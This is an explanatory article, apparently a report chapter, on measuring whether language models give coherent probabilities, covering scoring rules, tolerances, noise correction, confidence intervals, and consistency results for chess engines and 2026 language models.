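The profit available from betting against an incoherent model means something even if nobody places the bets. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, measure incoherence as the distance from a set of probabilities to the nearest coherent set. They draw on an earlier theorem about *proper* scoring rules, under which forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. For any such rule, if distance is defined to match it, the nearest coherent forecast scores better than the incoherent one whatever happens, by at least the distance between them.

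If a model gives A a probability of 0.5 and not-A a probability of 0.6, the nearest coherent forecast is 0.45 and 0.55. Under the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule, the original answers total 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 if A happens, and the corrected ones total 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605. If A doesn't happen, the totals are 0.41 and 0.405. The correction improves the score by 0.005 in both cases. The improvement is the same for answers of 0.89 and 0.01, whose nearest coherent forecast is 0.94 and 0.06.

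The logarithmic score gives a different result. It penalises a forecaster by −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it penalises confident mistakes very heavily. For a negation pair, the guaranteed improvement under this score equals the bettor's profit, which is 0.010 for the answers 0.5 and 0.6 and 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01. Whether the two pairs are equally bad therefore depends on how heavily confident mistakes are penalised. Someone who judges forecasts by the Brier score has reason to use the plain difference, while the profit is a better choice for someone who cares a great deal about the gap between 90% and 99%.

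Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, computed the largest profit a bettor could make from a Dutch book (a set of bets that makes money whatever happens) on events generated from stock-return data. They found more incoherence when the events had richer logical relationships. Some increase is expected, since each extra relationship can give the bettor new opportunities. The same profit may therefore mean less for a large set of closely connected questions than for a single pair.

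### Comparison with a simulated forecaster

Paleka and colleagues use a second measure, the *frequentist* metric. Suppose a forecaster has a perfect simulator of the world and answers a question by running it 400 times and reporting how often the event happens. If the true chance is 50%, the forecaster's answers vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025. If the forecaster runs 400 new simulations for the opposite question, the two answers will seldom add to exactly 1, even though the simulator is coherent.

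The metric expresses a model's residual as a multiple of the spread that this forecaster would show. For negation, writing q for the model's answer about A and r for its answer about not A, the number of standard deviations is

|q + r − 1| / (0.05 × √(q(1 − q) + r(1 − r) + 0.001)).

The 0.05 is 1/√400, and the 0.001 prevents division by zero when both answers are 0 or 1. A test fails above 2.58 standard deviations, which the imaginary forecaster would exceed about 1% of the time. For example, answers of 0.5 and 0.6 are 2.9 standard deviations from agreement and fail, while 0.5 and 0.59 are just under 2.6 and narrowly pass.

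The number 400 is also a convention. Paleka and colleagues picked it so that the metric would roughly match their mark for the bettor's profit. For answers near 50%, the tolerance would be about 0.18 with 100 simulations and about 0.018 with 10,000. A tester has to measure separately how much a real model's answers vary, because the number 400 is not an estimate of that.

For longer identities, the formula weights each answer by how much it affects the residual. In the textile plant example, the direct answer of 0.25 fell 0.057 short of the decomposition. An error in the direct answer changes the residual by the same amount, while an error in the probability that the Gazette is careful changes it by only about a quarter as much, because the two conditional answers, 0.114 and 0.374, differ by 0.26. The 0.057 gap comes to about 2 standard deviations, so the model passes.

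The table compares the measures on four pairs of estimates, each pair for the same event.

| Two estimates | Difference | Log-odds difference | Guaranteed profit | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.04 | $0.0001 | 0.3 |
| 0.40 and 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.41 | $0.010 | 2.9 |
| 0.89 and 0.99 | 0.10 | 2.50 | $0.057 | 6.1 |
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0.009 | 2.31 | $0.005 | 1.7 |

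In the last row, the two answers differ tenfold on the probability of a rare event. They count as consistent under both thresholds that Paleka and colleagues use, and would under almost any limit on the difference between the two probabilities. Only the difference in log-odds is large. If the event is a dam failure, this disagreement may matter more than any other in the table.

The profit and standard-deviation cutoffs give similar failure rates for negation, but not for every identity. Paleka and colleagues tested o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI reasoning model, on questions from forecasting sites and applied both cutoffs to the same answers. The model failed 58% of the negation tests under the profit cutoff and 61% under the standard-deviation cutoff. For the law of total probability, the rates were 47% and 69%.

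### One chess engine, many failure rates

A 2023 experiment shows how strongly a failure rate depends on the tolerance. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human. Leela rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), with 0 for a draw. The team generated 200,000 positions without pawns or castling, where rotating or reflecting the board can't change who is winning. They applied seven rotations and reflections to each position and recorded the largest difference between Leela's evaluations. They ran the engine almost fully deterministically, so randomness had a negligible effect.

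Three other checks each used 400,000 positions from games between strong players. The evaluation should stay the same, apart from the change of viewpoint, after a player makes the only legal move or the move Leela recommends, and when White and Black swap places. The table gives the share of positions where the difference exceeded each tolerance.

| Change to the position | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
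|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap White and Black | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Leela failed one in five of the rotation and reflection tests with a tolerance of 0.05 and about one in 170 with 0.25, and neither failure rate is more correct.

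Comparisons also depend on the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, Leela failed about equally often on rotated boards and recommended moves. With a tolerance of 0.1, it failed more than twice as often on rotated boards as on recommended moves. Giving Leela eight times as much search per position cut its failure rate on recommended moves to a third with a tolerance of 0.05 (from 19.5% to 6.5%) and to about a seventh with a tolerance of 0.25 (from 0.2% to 0.03%).

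The choice of tolerance can even reverse a comparison between two ways of finding failures. Besides testing random positions, Fluri and colleagues searched with a *genetic algorithm*, which repeatedly altered and recombined the positions where Leela had done worst. In a version of Leela with a longer search, differences exceeded 0.05 in 15.0% of the random positions and 8.9% of the algorithm's positions. They exceeded 0.75 in 0.01% of the random positions and 0.09% of the algorithm's. A tester with a tolerance of 0.05 would have concluded that the algorithm was worse than random search at finding failures, although it found the most serious ones at nine times the rate.

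The choice of measure can also change which language model looks more consistent. Li and colleagues compared the probabilities that Qwen3.8-27B stated for negation pairs with those from Jev. Qwen missed by more than 0.1 in 11.9% of pairs and Jev in 19.0%, so Qwen looks more consistent by that count. But Qwen's failures were much larger. Its average miss was 0.122 and Jev's was 0.064, so Jev looks more consistent by that measure.

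Testers should report the failure rate at every tolerance, as a curve that falls as the tolerance increases. The curve's height at 0.1 is the failure rate at that tolerance, and the area under the whole curve is the average absolute residual. If one model's curve lies below another's everywhere, that model is more consistent at every tolerance on that scale. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the tolerance. Testers who publish a single failure rate should choose the tolerance before seeing the results, because otherwise they could easily pick one that favours a particular model.

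Curves are comparable only if the scale means the same thing for both systems. On rotated and reflected boards, Stockfish had fewer differences above 0.05 than Leela (7.5% against 20.2%) but far more above 0.5 (1.8% against 0.09%). Fluri and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, because Stockfish can report a certain win when a win is only very likely, which inflates the differences between its evaluations. Leela reports a certain win only when it has found a forced checkmate.

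### Setting the tolerance from the decision

Anyone using a model's answers for a particular purpose can work out how much inconsistency is acceptable. Suppose the organiser of an outdoor event can hire a tent for $2,000, and rain without a tent would cost $10,000. Hiring the tent is worthwhile if the chance of rain is above 20%. A model gives rain a 15% chance but, in reply to a separate question, gives no rain a 75% chance, which implies a 25% chance of rain, so the two answers lead to different decisions about the tent.

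The two answers lead to different decisions. If 15% is right, the average loss without a tent is $1,500, so hiring one for $2,000 wastes $500. If 25% is right, the average loss without a tent is $2,500, so not hiring one wastes $500. Acting on one answer when the other is right can't cost more on average than the gap between them multiplied by the amount at stake, here 0.1 × $10,000 = $1,000. The tolerance is therefore the acceptable average loss divided by the amount at stake. An organiser who doesn't mind losing $200 on average can accept a gap of 0.02. This calculation assumes that one of the answers is right, so it doesn't limit the cost if both are wrong.

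The size of the gap matters less when both answers lead to the same decision. If the model had implied a 60% chance of rain in one answer and 70% in the other, the organiser would hire the tent either way. For a user who only wants to know whether something is more likely than not, the inconsistency that matters is putting a statement and its negation both above 50%, or both below. Li and colleagues found 57 such cases for Qwen and 32 for Jev. Jev is therefore the more consistent model for this user, even though it missed by more than 0.1 more often than Qwen did.

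In chess, a small gap usually does little harm, because choosing the worse of two nearly equal moves barely weakens a player's position. A large gap can lose the game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to force checkmate. The large gaps on the right of the table therefore matter more to a chess player than the small ones, even though they are rarer.

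For rare disasters, the tolerance should limit the ratio between the two answers, or their difference in log-odds. If the probability that a dam fails is 0.01 instead of 0.001, the expected loss is ten times as high, and so is the amount worth spending to prevent the failure.

A tolerance can also be too small to be useful, because some identities hold only approximately. Leela's evaluation can legitimately change a little after the recommended move, because the game is one move closer to its end and less uncertain. Fluri and colleagues estimate this change at about 1/N when N moves remain, counting each player's moves separately. With 40 moves left, that is 0.025, so a tolerance of 0.01 would count correct evaluations as failures.

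Rounding has a similar effect. Fluri and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often gave probabilities in multiples of 5%. Each answer can then be off by up to 0.025, and the sum of a negation pair by up to 0.05. With four answers, as in the identity for "either" and "both", the total error can reach 0.1. The organiser's tolerance of 0.02 is too small for a model that rounds this way, because a consistent forecaster could fail through rounding alone. Rounding to the nearest percent would reduce the error for a negation pair to at most 0.01, but that only helps if the second digit doesn't change at random between calls.

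## How is random variation told apart from a real contradiction?

If a tester asks a model the same question 40 times, the average of the first 20 answers will rarely equal the average of the last 20. This chance difference can't be a contradiction, since the question didn't change. But if the last 20 answers were replies to a paraphrase, the same difference would look like inconsistency.

Random variation alone can produce a large gap between a model's average answers to two questions. Suppose the answers to each question have a variance of 0.04, or a standard deviation of 0.2. An average of 20 answers then has a variance of 0.04 / 20 = 0.002, and the difference between two such averages has a variance of 0.004. The standard deviation of that difference is 0.063, so a gap of about six percentage points is normal even if both sets of answers come from the same distribution.

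### Subtracting the noise

Caspar Oesterheld, who studies whether consistency can measure a model's competence at philosophy, uses a formula that removes this effect on average. Let X and Y be the model's answers to two questions that should get the same answer, and let x and y be the averages the tester would get from unlimited calls. The tester wants to know (x − y)² but has only X̄ and Ȳ, the averages of n answers to each question.

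For any random quantity, the average of its square equals the square of its average plus its variance. If the calls are independent, the variance of X̄ − Ȳ is (Var X + Var Y)/n, so

average of (X̄ − Ȳ)² = (x − y)² + (Var X + Var Y)/n.

The squared gap between the sample averages is therefore too large on average, by exactly the last term. Subtracting that term gives an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average:

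estimate of (x − y)² = (X̄ − Ȳ)² − (Var X + Var Y)/n.

The tester doesn't know the true variances but can estimate them from the answers if there are at least two for each question. The formula also works for a negation pair, with 1 − Y in place of Y.

Suppose the averages are 0.62 and 0.55, both variances are 0.04 and n is 20. The squared gap is 0.07² = 0.0049 and the correction is 0.08 / 20 = 0.0040. Subtracting the correction leaves an estimate of 0.0009, so noise would explain most of the observed gap.

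The estimate can be negative, even though a squared gap can't be. If the averages had been 0.60 and 0.57, the estimate would have been 0.0009 − 0.0040 = −0.0031. When the true gap is zero, the estimates average zero, so some must be negative. About two thirds of them are, if the averages are normally distributed. Replacing each negative estimate with zero would bring the bias back. In this example, a perfectly consistent model would then appear to have an average squared gap of about 0.0019.

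A single estimate gives very little information. Even if the true gap were zero, the estimates in this example would have a standard deviation of about 0.006, far more than 0.0009. The method becomes useful when a tester averages over many pairs. Oesterheld had models score written critiques and 398 reworded versions from 0 to 1. Each wording got 20 to 40 scores, with more for models whose scores varied more. Oesterheld squares the gap because the absolute gap probably has no comparable unbiased estimate.

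The scale used for averaging also matters. If a model answers one question with a probability of 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half, its average answer is 0.7, but averaging the log-odds gives a probability of 0.75. If the model always answers 0.7 to a paraphrase of that question, the two averages match on the probability scale but not on the log-odds scale, so testers should choose the scale before they average.

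Setting the temperature to zero is a poor way to avoid noise. Suppose a model answers "yes" to one wording in 55% of samples and to another in 45%. At temperature zero it answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, so a gap of 10 percentage points becomes a contradiction. If the figures were 95% and 55%, it would answer "yes" to both, and a gap of 40 points would disappear. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature for a similar reason. Repeated sampling reduces the variation between answers to one question, but lowering the temperature can turn that into variation between questions, which resampling doesn't reduce.

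A tester can check the whole procedure by running it on a case where it should find no difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures how further training changes a model's behaviour, and checks its method by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model. In a consistency test, the tester can treat two batches of answers to one question as if they were answers to two paraphrases.

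### A model that always gives the same score

A model can get a very small squared gap by scoring everything about the same. Some of the prompts Oesterheld tried could have caused this, because all their examples had low scores. Oesterheld therefore divides the average squared gap by the variance of the model's scores over the whole dataset.

Suppose one model has an average squared gap of 0.0009 and a score variance of 0.09. Another scores everything close to 0.5, with an average squared gap of 0.0001 and a variance of 0.0002. Judged by the average squared gap alone, the second model looks nine times as consistent. Dividing each model's gap by its variance gives 0.01 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the first now looks 50 times as consistent.

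However, the division rewards anything that increases the variance. Oesterheld points out that a model could achieve this by often giving scores of 0 and 1, which might even make it easier to give a critique and its paraphrase the same score. If developers trained a model to do well on this measure, it might learn to exaggerate. (Oesterheld also compares the measure with the models' competence, which a later section discusses.)

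### Separating noise from persistent inconsistency

Sampling answers to one wording repeatedly reveals only part of the variation in a model's answers. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, gave four models questions in seven equivalent wordings and sampled five answers to each wording. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, two answers from the small open-weight model Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Changing the wording made more difference than resampling in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set.

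Whether variation between wordings counts as noise depends on the test. In a paraphrase test such as Oesterheld's, a gap between the answers to different wordings is the inconsistency being measured. Potash tests the law of total probability and treats such gaps as noise, because the study looks for residuals that remain however the questions are worded. Potash put some of the items to each model in three wordings, which began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". This produced three residuals for each of 83 question tuples.

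Write rᵢₖ for the residual of tuple i in wording k. Potash splits it into a part that stays the same and a part that changes with the wording:

rᵢₖ = μᵢ + eᵢₖ.

Noise is the typical size of e. To estimate it, Potash computes the variance of the three residuals for each tuple and averages these variances to get σ². The noise is σ. Persistent inconsistency is the typical size of μ. Writing r̄ᵢ for the average of a tuple's three residuals,

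persistent inconsistency = √(average of r̄ᵢ² − σ²/3),

or zero if the quantity under the root is negative. The σ²/3 has the same purpose as Oesterheld's correction, since an average of three residuals still contains a third of the noise variance.

The persistent part can be divided further. Its *direction* is the average of μᵢ over all tuples, which shows whether direct answers tend to be higher or lower than decompositions. Its *spread* is the standard deviation of μᵢ from one tuple to another. They combine as

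persistent² = direction² + spread².

Suppose a test has only two tuples, with residuals of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 for one and −0.4, −0.1 and −0.1 for the other. The averages are 0.3 and −0.2, and each set has a variance of 0.03, so the noise is √0.03 ≈ 0.17. The mean of the squared averages is (0.09 + 0.04)/2 = 0.065. Subtracting 0.03/3 = 0.01 for noise leaves 0.055, so the persistent part is √0.055 ≈ 0.23. The direction, which is the mean of the two averages, is only 0.05, so nearly all of the persistent part is spread.

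If a model's persistent inconsistency were all direction, with the same error on every tuple, a developer could correct it by subtracting a constant. This doesn't work for spread, because the errors differ from tuple to tuple. Spread is also easy to miss, since positive and negative errors cancel in an average. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives an example. Two compressed versions of one model differed by only 0.58 percentage points in accuracy on 1,000 mathematics problems, but only the first was right on 9.1% of the problems and only the second on 8.5%.

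### Two models with the same average residual

Potash's results for Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash show why the decomposition is useful. The figures are in log-odds, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where Potash gives them.

| | GLM 5.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute residual, first wording | 0.26 (0.20 to 0.33) | 0.26 (0.19 to 0.34) |
| Noise | 0.53 | 0.50 |
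| Persistent inconsistency | 0.11 (0 to 0.25) | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Spread | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Direction | −0.07 | −0.11 |

By the usual measure, in the first row, the two models are equally inconsistent, and they are about equally noisy. But GLM's residuals mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, while Gemini's scatter around other values. (The first row isn't directly comparable with the rest, because it covers more items and the other measures give large residuals more weight.)

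The evidence is stronger for Gemini's inconsistency than for the difference between the models. Gemini's interval excludes zero, so Potash concludes that Gemini has some persistent inconsistency. GLM's interval includes zero, but that doesn't show GLM has none. The two intervals also overlap between 0.10 and 0.25. Potash tests for differences between models only on the mean residual, where these two are practically tied. Potash warns that the formula tends to overestimate when the true value is near zero, so an estimate such as GLM's 0.11 is weak evidence on its own.

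"Persistent" here means persistent across three very similar wordings. A residual that survives all three might disappear if the tester rewrote the whole question.

### Detectable is not the same as large

With enough calls, a tester can detect a gap of any size. If answers have a variance of 0.04, about 63 calls per question give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.1 at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. A gap of 0.01 takes about 6,300 calls, and a gap of 0.005 about 25,000. Automated calls can be cheap enough for this, but the organiser of the outdoor event, who could accept a gap of 0.02, has no reason to care about one of 0.005.

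A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true gap were zero. It doesn't distinguish a large gap in a small sample from a small gap in a large one. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, illustrates this with two imaginary trials of a reading app. In one, 100 pupils with the app outscore 100 without it by 0.30 standard deviations. In the other, each group has 10,000 pupils and the gap is 0.03 standard deviations. Both trials give p = 0.034.

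A confidence interval is more informative because it can be compared with the tolerance. The method behind a 95% interval captures the true value in about 95% of studies. For the averages of 0.62 and 0.55 above, the interval for the gap runs from about −0.05 to 0.19, which is inconclusive with a tolerance of 0.02. An interval from 0.003 to 0.007 would show that the gap is real but too small to matter, and one from 0.04 to 0.10 would show a failure.

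Singh stresses that failing to find a gap doesn't show that two answers agree, since a small test may be unable to detect one. To show agreement, the tester needs an interval, normally a 90% one, that lies entirely within the tolerance. In the running example, a tolerance of 0.02 would require about 1,700 calls per question, even if the true gap were zero and the tester accepted a one-in-five chance of an inconclusive result. Halving the tolerance would quadruple the number of calls.

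*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, had more than 11,000 paired trials, enough to detect effects too small to matter in practice. It therefore reports the smallest tolerance its data would support. A consistency test could do the same, so that readers could compare that tolerance with the one their own decisions require.

### Shared answers and repeated tests

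Potash computes confidence intervals with a *bootstrap*. The method draws 83 tuples at random from the original 83, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. It does this 2,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

This treats the 83 tuples as independent, but they come from only 57 items. Some items supply two identities with the same direct answer, so an answer that is too high makes both residuals too high. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow. As a rough guide, if all the tuples varied equally and the two from one item had a correlation of 0.5, the intervals should be about 15% wider. That would move the lower end of Gemini's interval, now 0.10, closer to zero.

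The remedy is to resample whole items, keeping all the tuples from each item together. Kaplan does this for questions with six paraphrases each. Miller found that accounting for grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage.

Testing many tuples produces false alarms even if the model is perfectly consistent. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per test, checking 5,000 tuples separately would produce an average of 250 apparent contradictions. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged tuples. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05 divided by the number of tests, and flags the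 tuple with that p-value and all those before it.

Potash compared seven models in 21 pairs and applied the Bonferroni correction. The difference in mean residual between Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 had a p-value of about 0.006 before the correction and 0.13 after it, so Potash doesn't count it as established.

The tuples with the largest residuals are usually inconsistent, but chance has usually inflated their residuals too. A tester who picks out these tuples should ask the questions again and report only the new residuals. The tester should also fix the number of calls in advance. In a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, researchers who checked their results up to 100 times and stopped as soon as p fell below 0.05 found a false effect in 37.6% of studies.

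### How many calls does a tester need?

A tester can spend extra calls on more repeats, more wordings or more tuples. Suppose a tester asks one question in q wordings and samples r answers to each. If W is the variance between wordings and S is the variance between repeated answers, the variance of the overall average is

W/q + S/(q × r).

This is a simplified version of a formula that Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies to essay-style ratings by language models. With W = 0.03 and S = 0.04, 12 calls to one wording give a variance of 0.033, three calls to each of four wordings give 0.011, and one call to each of 12 wordings gives 0.006. Repeating a single wording can never bring the variance below 0.03. In Kishore's simulated data, using one wording five times raised a measure of reliability from 0.74 to 0.78, while using four wordings once each raised it to 0.84.

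Repeating or rewording questions doesn't help if the tester happens to choose unusually easy or hard tuples. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this *data noise*, and calls the variation in answers to a given question *prediction noise*. Only more tuples reduce data noise. In an example from Miller with right-or-wrong answers, collecting two answers to each question instead of one cuts the total variance of the average score by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

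The best balance between questions and repeats also depends on the estimator. Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, studies how often a model's yes/no answers to a question differ from its most common answer. The simple estimate of this rate is too low when each question is repeated only a few times, and adding questions doesn't correct it. Nowak therefore favours many repeats, splitting a budget of 10,000 calls into about 63 questions with 160 calls each.

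The unbiased squared-gap estimate avoids this problem, so the best number of repeats doesn't grow with the budget. If answers have a variance of 0.04 and the true squared gaps have a standard deviation of 0.005 across pairs, about 23 calls per question is best, and any further calls should go to new pairs. This is close to the 20 to 40 that Oesterheld used. A tester won't know the variance and standard deviation in advance, but can estimate them roughly from a small pilot study.

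Adding more tuples doesn't remove an error they all share. If the phrase "What is the probability that" raised every direct answer slightly, a test that always used it would give an increasingly precise estimate of the wrong number. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows that confidence intervals that ignore such shared effects become less reliable as the number of questions grows. But wording can have only a small effect on an overall average. Across four versions of a prompt, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%.

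### When averaging helps

Averaging reduces noise but leaves persistent inconsistency unchanged. Under Potash's model, the typical residual after averaging over k wordings is √(persistent² + noise²/k). The table applies this formula to the estimates for GLM and Gemini, assuming that further wordings would behave like the first three.

| Wordings averaged | GLM 5.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
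| 1 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

With one wording, the two models have similar typical residuals. With ten, GLM's falls by almost two thirds and Gemini's by less than half, and another 90 wordings would barely reduce Gemini's further. GLM's advantage is uncertain, because if its persistent part were 0.25, the upper end of its confidence interval, its residual would fall little more than Gemini's.

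Averaging over wordings is therefore a sensible remedy for a model whose residuals are mostly noise, as long as its users can make several calls per question. For a model whose residuals persist, averaging measures the disagreement between the direct answer and the decomposition more precisely, but the user still has to decide which to trust.

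## How consistent are current models on facts and probabilities?

The simplest equality to test is that rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 models with two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two sets of mathematics problems, the grade-school GSM8K and the harder MATH-500.

The team used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write several paraphrases of each question. They discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original and ran two automatic checks for changes in meaning. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs of questions and paraphrases and confirmed 92% to 98% of them as valid, depending on the dataset.

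Each answer was graded as correct, incorrect or, for factual questions, not attempted. The first number in each table cell is the percentage of questions where the original wording's grade differed from the most common grade across all wordings. The second is the percentage where at least two wordings got different grades.

| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
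| GPT-4.1 | 13.9 / 29.7 | 9.1 / 21.0 | 3.1 / 15.1 | 4.9 / 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 19.1 / 33.8 | 16.4 / 28.3 | 2.9 / 16.4 | 9.7 / 11.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 15.0 / 35.5 | 13.7 / 25.8 | 4.1 / 16.5 | 6.2 / 12.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 21.8 / 47.2 | 23.1 / 39.2 | 11.4 / 31.7 | 11.9 / 21.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6 / 4.2 | 19.0 / 29.9 | 10.6 / 28.5 | 22.0 / 31.8 |

Overall scores can hide these changes. Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA with the original wordings, and it got the same score when the team used its most common grade across wordings for each question. The grade changed on 23.1% of the questions, but the correct answers the model gained from rewording offset the ones it lost.

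A low rate of inconsistency can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B looks very consistent on SimpleQA, but in a run on part of that dataset it declined to answer 95% of the questions. The grades also miss some disagreements, because two different wrong answers both count as incorrect. Turning off random sampling, as the team did, can also exaggerate or hide differences between wordings.

All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) gives newer results for Jev, the TypeSafe model that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev chose a level of remedy for complaints that other models had rewritten in 36 ways. It chose the same level every time for 63% of complaints when GPT-4o-mini rewrote them, and for 74% when GPT-5-mini did. Even for those complaints, the probability it gave to a monetary remedy varied by more than 0.10 about a quarter of the time. This variation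 would not show up in a test that records only the chosen level. Random noise and the order of the options together explained only 12% of the variation in that probability for a given complaint.

Older language models also did badly on the probability identities. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues called GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "very inconsistent" forecasters. A year later, o1-mini failed 58% of the negation pairs that Paleka and colleagues based on questions from forecasting sites.

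### Probabilities inferred from evidence

The textile plant item comes from a study in which Potash put 1,590 prompts to each of seven models in October 2026. The items are of four kinds:

- a news story, with reports from sources of unknown reliability (the textile plant is one of these)
- a broken pump with three possible faults and a log of inspection results
- a table of battery counts, with a question about what would have happened if technicians had charged every battery the same way
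- a claim with several parts, each of which sources of varying reliability confirm or dispute

Potash adapted its multi-part claims from HoVer, a collection of statements that take several facts to verify, and replaced the real names so that models couldn't answer from memory. One claim has three parts: Ostrander & Pell is a publisher based in the Halvard Building, it publishes Corwin Ashby, and Ashby writes about subjects such as the Cold War. The second part has a probability of 0.487. If it is true, the whole claim has a probability of 0.939, and if it is false, the whole claim is false. The claim's probability is therefore 0.487 × 0.939, or about 0.46.

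The news, pump and multi-part items come in two versions. One gives every probability as a number, and the other describes the probabilities in words, such as "almost always correct".

The table shows how far each model's direct answers were from its own decompositions. The mean residual is in log-odds. The next two columns give the mean and median gap in percentage points. The persistent part, shown with a 95% confidence interval, is what remains after removing noise from rewording.

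| Model | Mean residual | Mean gap | Median gap | Persistent part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.00 (0 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.21 (0 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.11 (0 to 0.25) |
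| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

These gaps are small on average, but models with similar averages can fail in different ways. DeepSeek is almost exactly consistent on most items, so its median gap is the same as GPT's, but it is badly off on a few, which makes the persistent part of its gap much larger than GPT's. Gemini and GLM tie in log-odds although GLM's gap is larger in percentage points, partly because Gemini gives more answers at or near 0 and 1, where log-odds magnify differences. When Potash clipped answers at 0.001 and 0.999 instead of 0.01 and 0.99, Gemini's mean residual rose from 0.26 to 0.37, while GLM's barely changed.

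The size of the residuals depended as much on the kind of item as on the model. When the prompt stated every number, no model's mean residual exceeded 0.055 on the pump or news items. The next table gives the mean residuals for the harder groups.

| Items | GPT | Opus | DeepSeek | Grok | Gemini | GLM | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump, in words | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
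| News, in words | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Several parts, with numbers | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Several parts, in words | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

Every model had its largest residuals on items that combined vague language with claims that had several parts, although for GPT and Opus these were only slightly larger than on the news items in words. Vague language alone doesn't explain the failures, since six of the seven models stayed at or below 0.11 on the pump items in words. Several-part claims alone don't explain them either, at least for GPT and Opus, which were nearly consistent on those claims when given the numbers.

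The models did well on simpler identities. For every model, the probabilities given to an event and its negation, or to a full list of possibilities, differed from a total of 1 by a median of at most 0.02. The models also did well on the battery items, except that DeepSeek and GLM each once gave the conditional probability where the question asked for the causal one, a confusion described earlier. DeepSeek put the chance that a slowly charged battery would keep its capacity at 0.6735, but its answers to the other questions implied the correct figure, 0.605.

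The averages in the first table come from a small sample of 90 items, only ten of which are pump or news items with every number stated. Claims with several parts make up 40 of the 90, so a different mix would have produced different averages. Potash also used only one way of asking the model to assume a condition. After correction for multiple comparisons, nine of the 21 differences between pairs of models were statistically significant. GPT and Opus were more consistent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku, but the data don't show how GPT ranks against Opus, or how Gemini, GLM and Haiku rank against one another.

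### A population and its parts

The law of total probability also applies to statistics about groups of people, so the figure for a population must equal the average of its subgroups' figures, weighted by subgroup size. Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, tested this by splitting a population in two, splitting each half again, and so on. They described each subgroup to a model, asked for an estimate, and combined the estimates into a figure for the whole population.

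Suppose a model estimates that 60% of a country's adults support a policy. In separate calls, it estimates support at 40% among the younger half and 60% among the older half. The halves imply 50% overall, so the residual is 0.10. If the tester then splits each half by education, the two estimates within each half must average to the model's figure for that half, and all four to its figure for the country. Each further split adds more equations that the estimates must satisfy.

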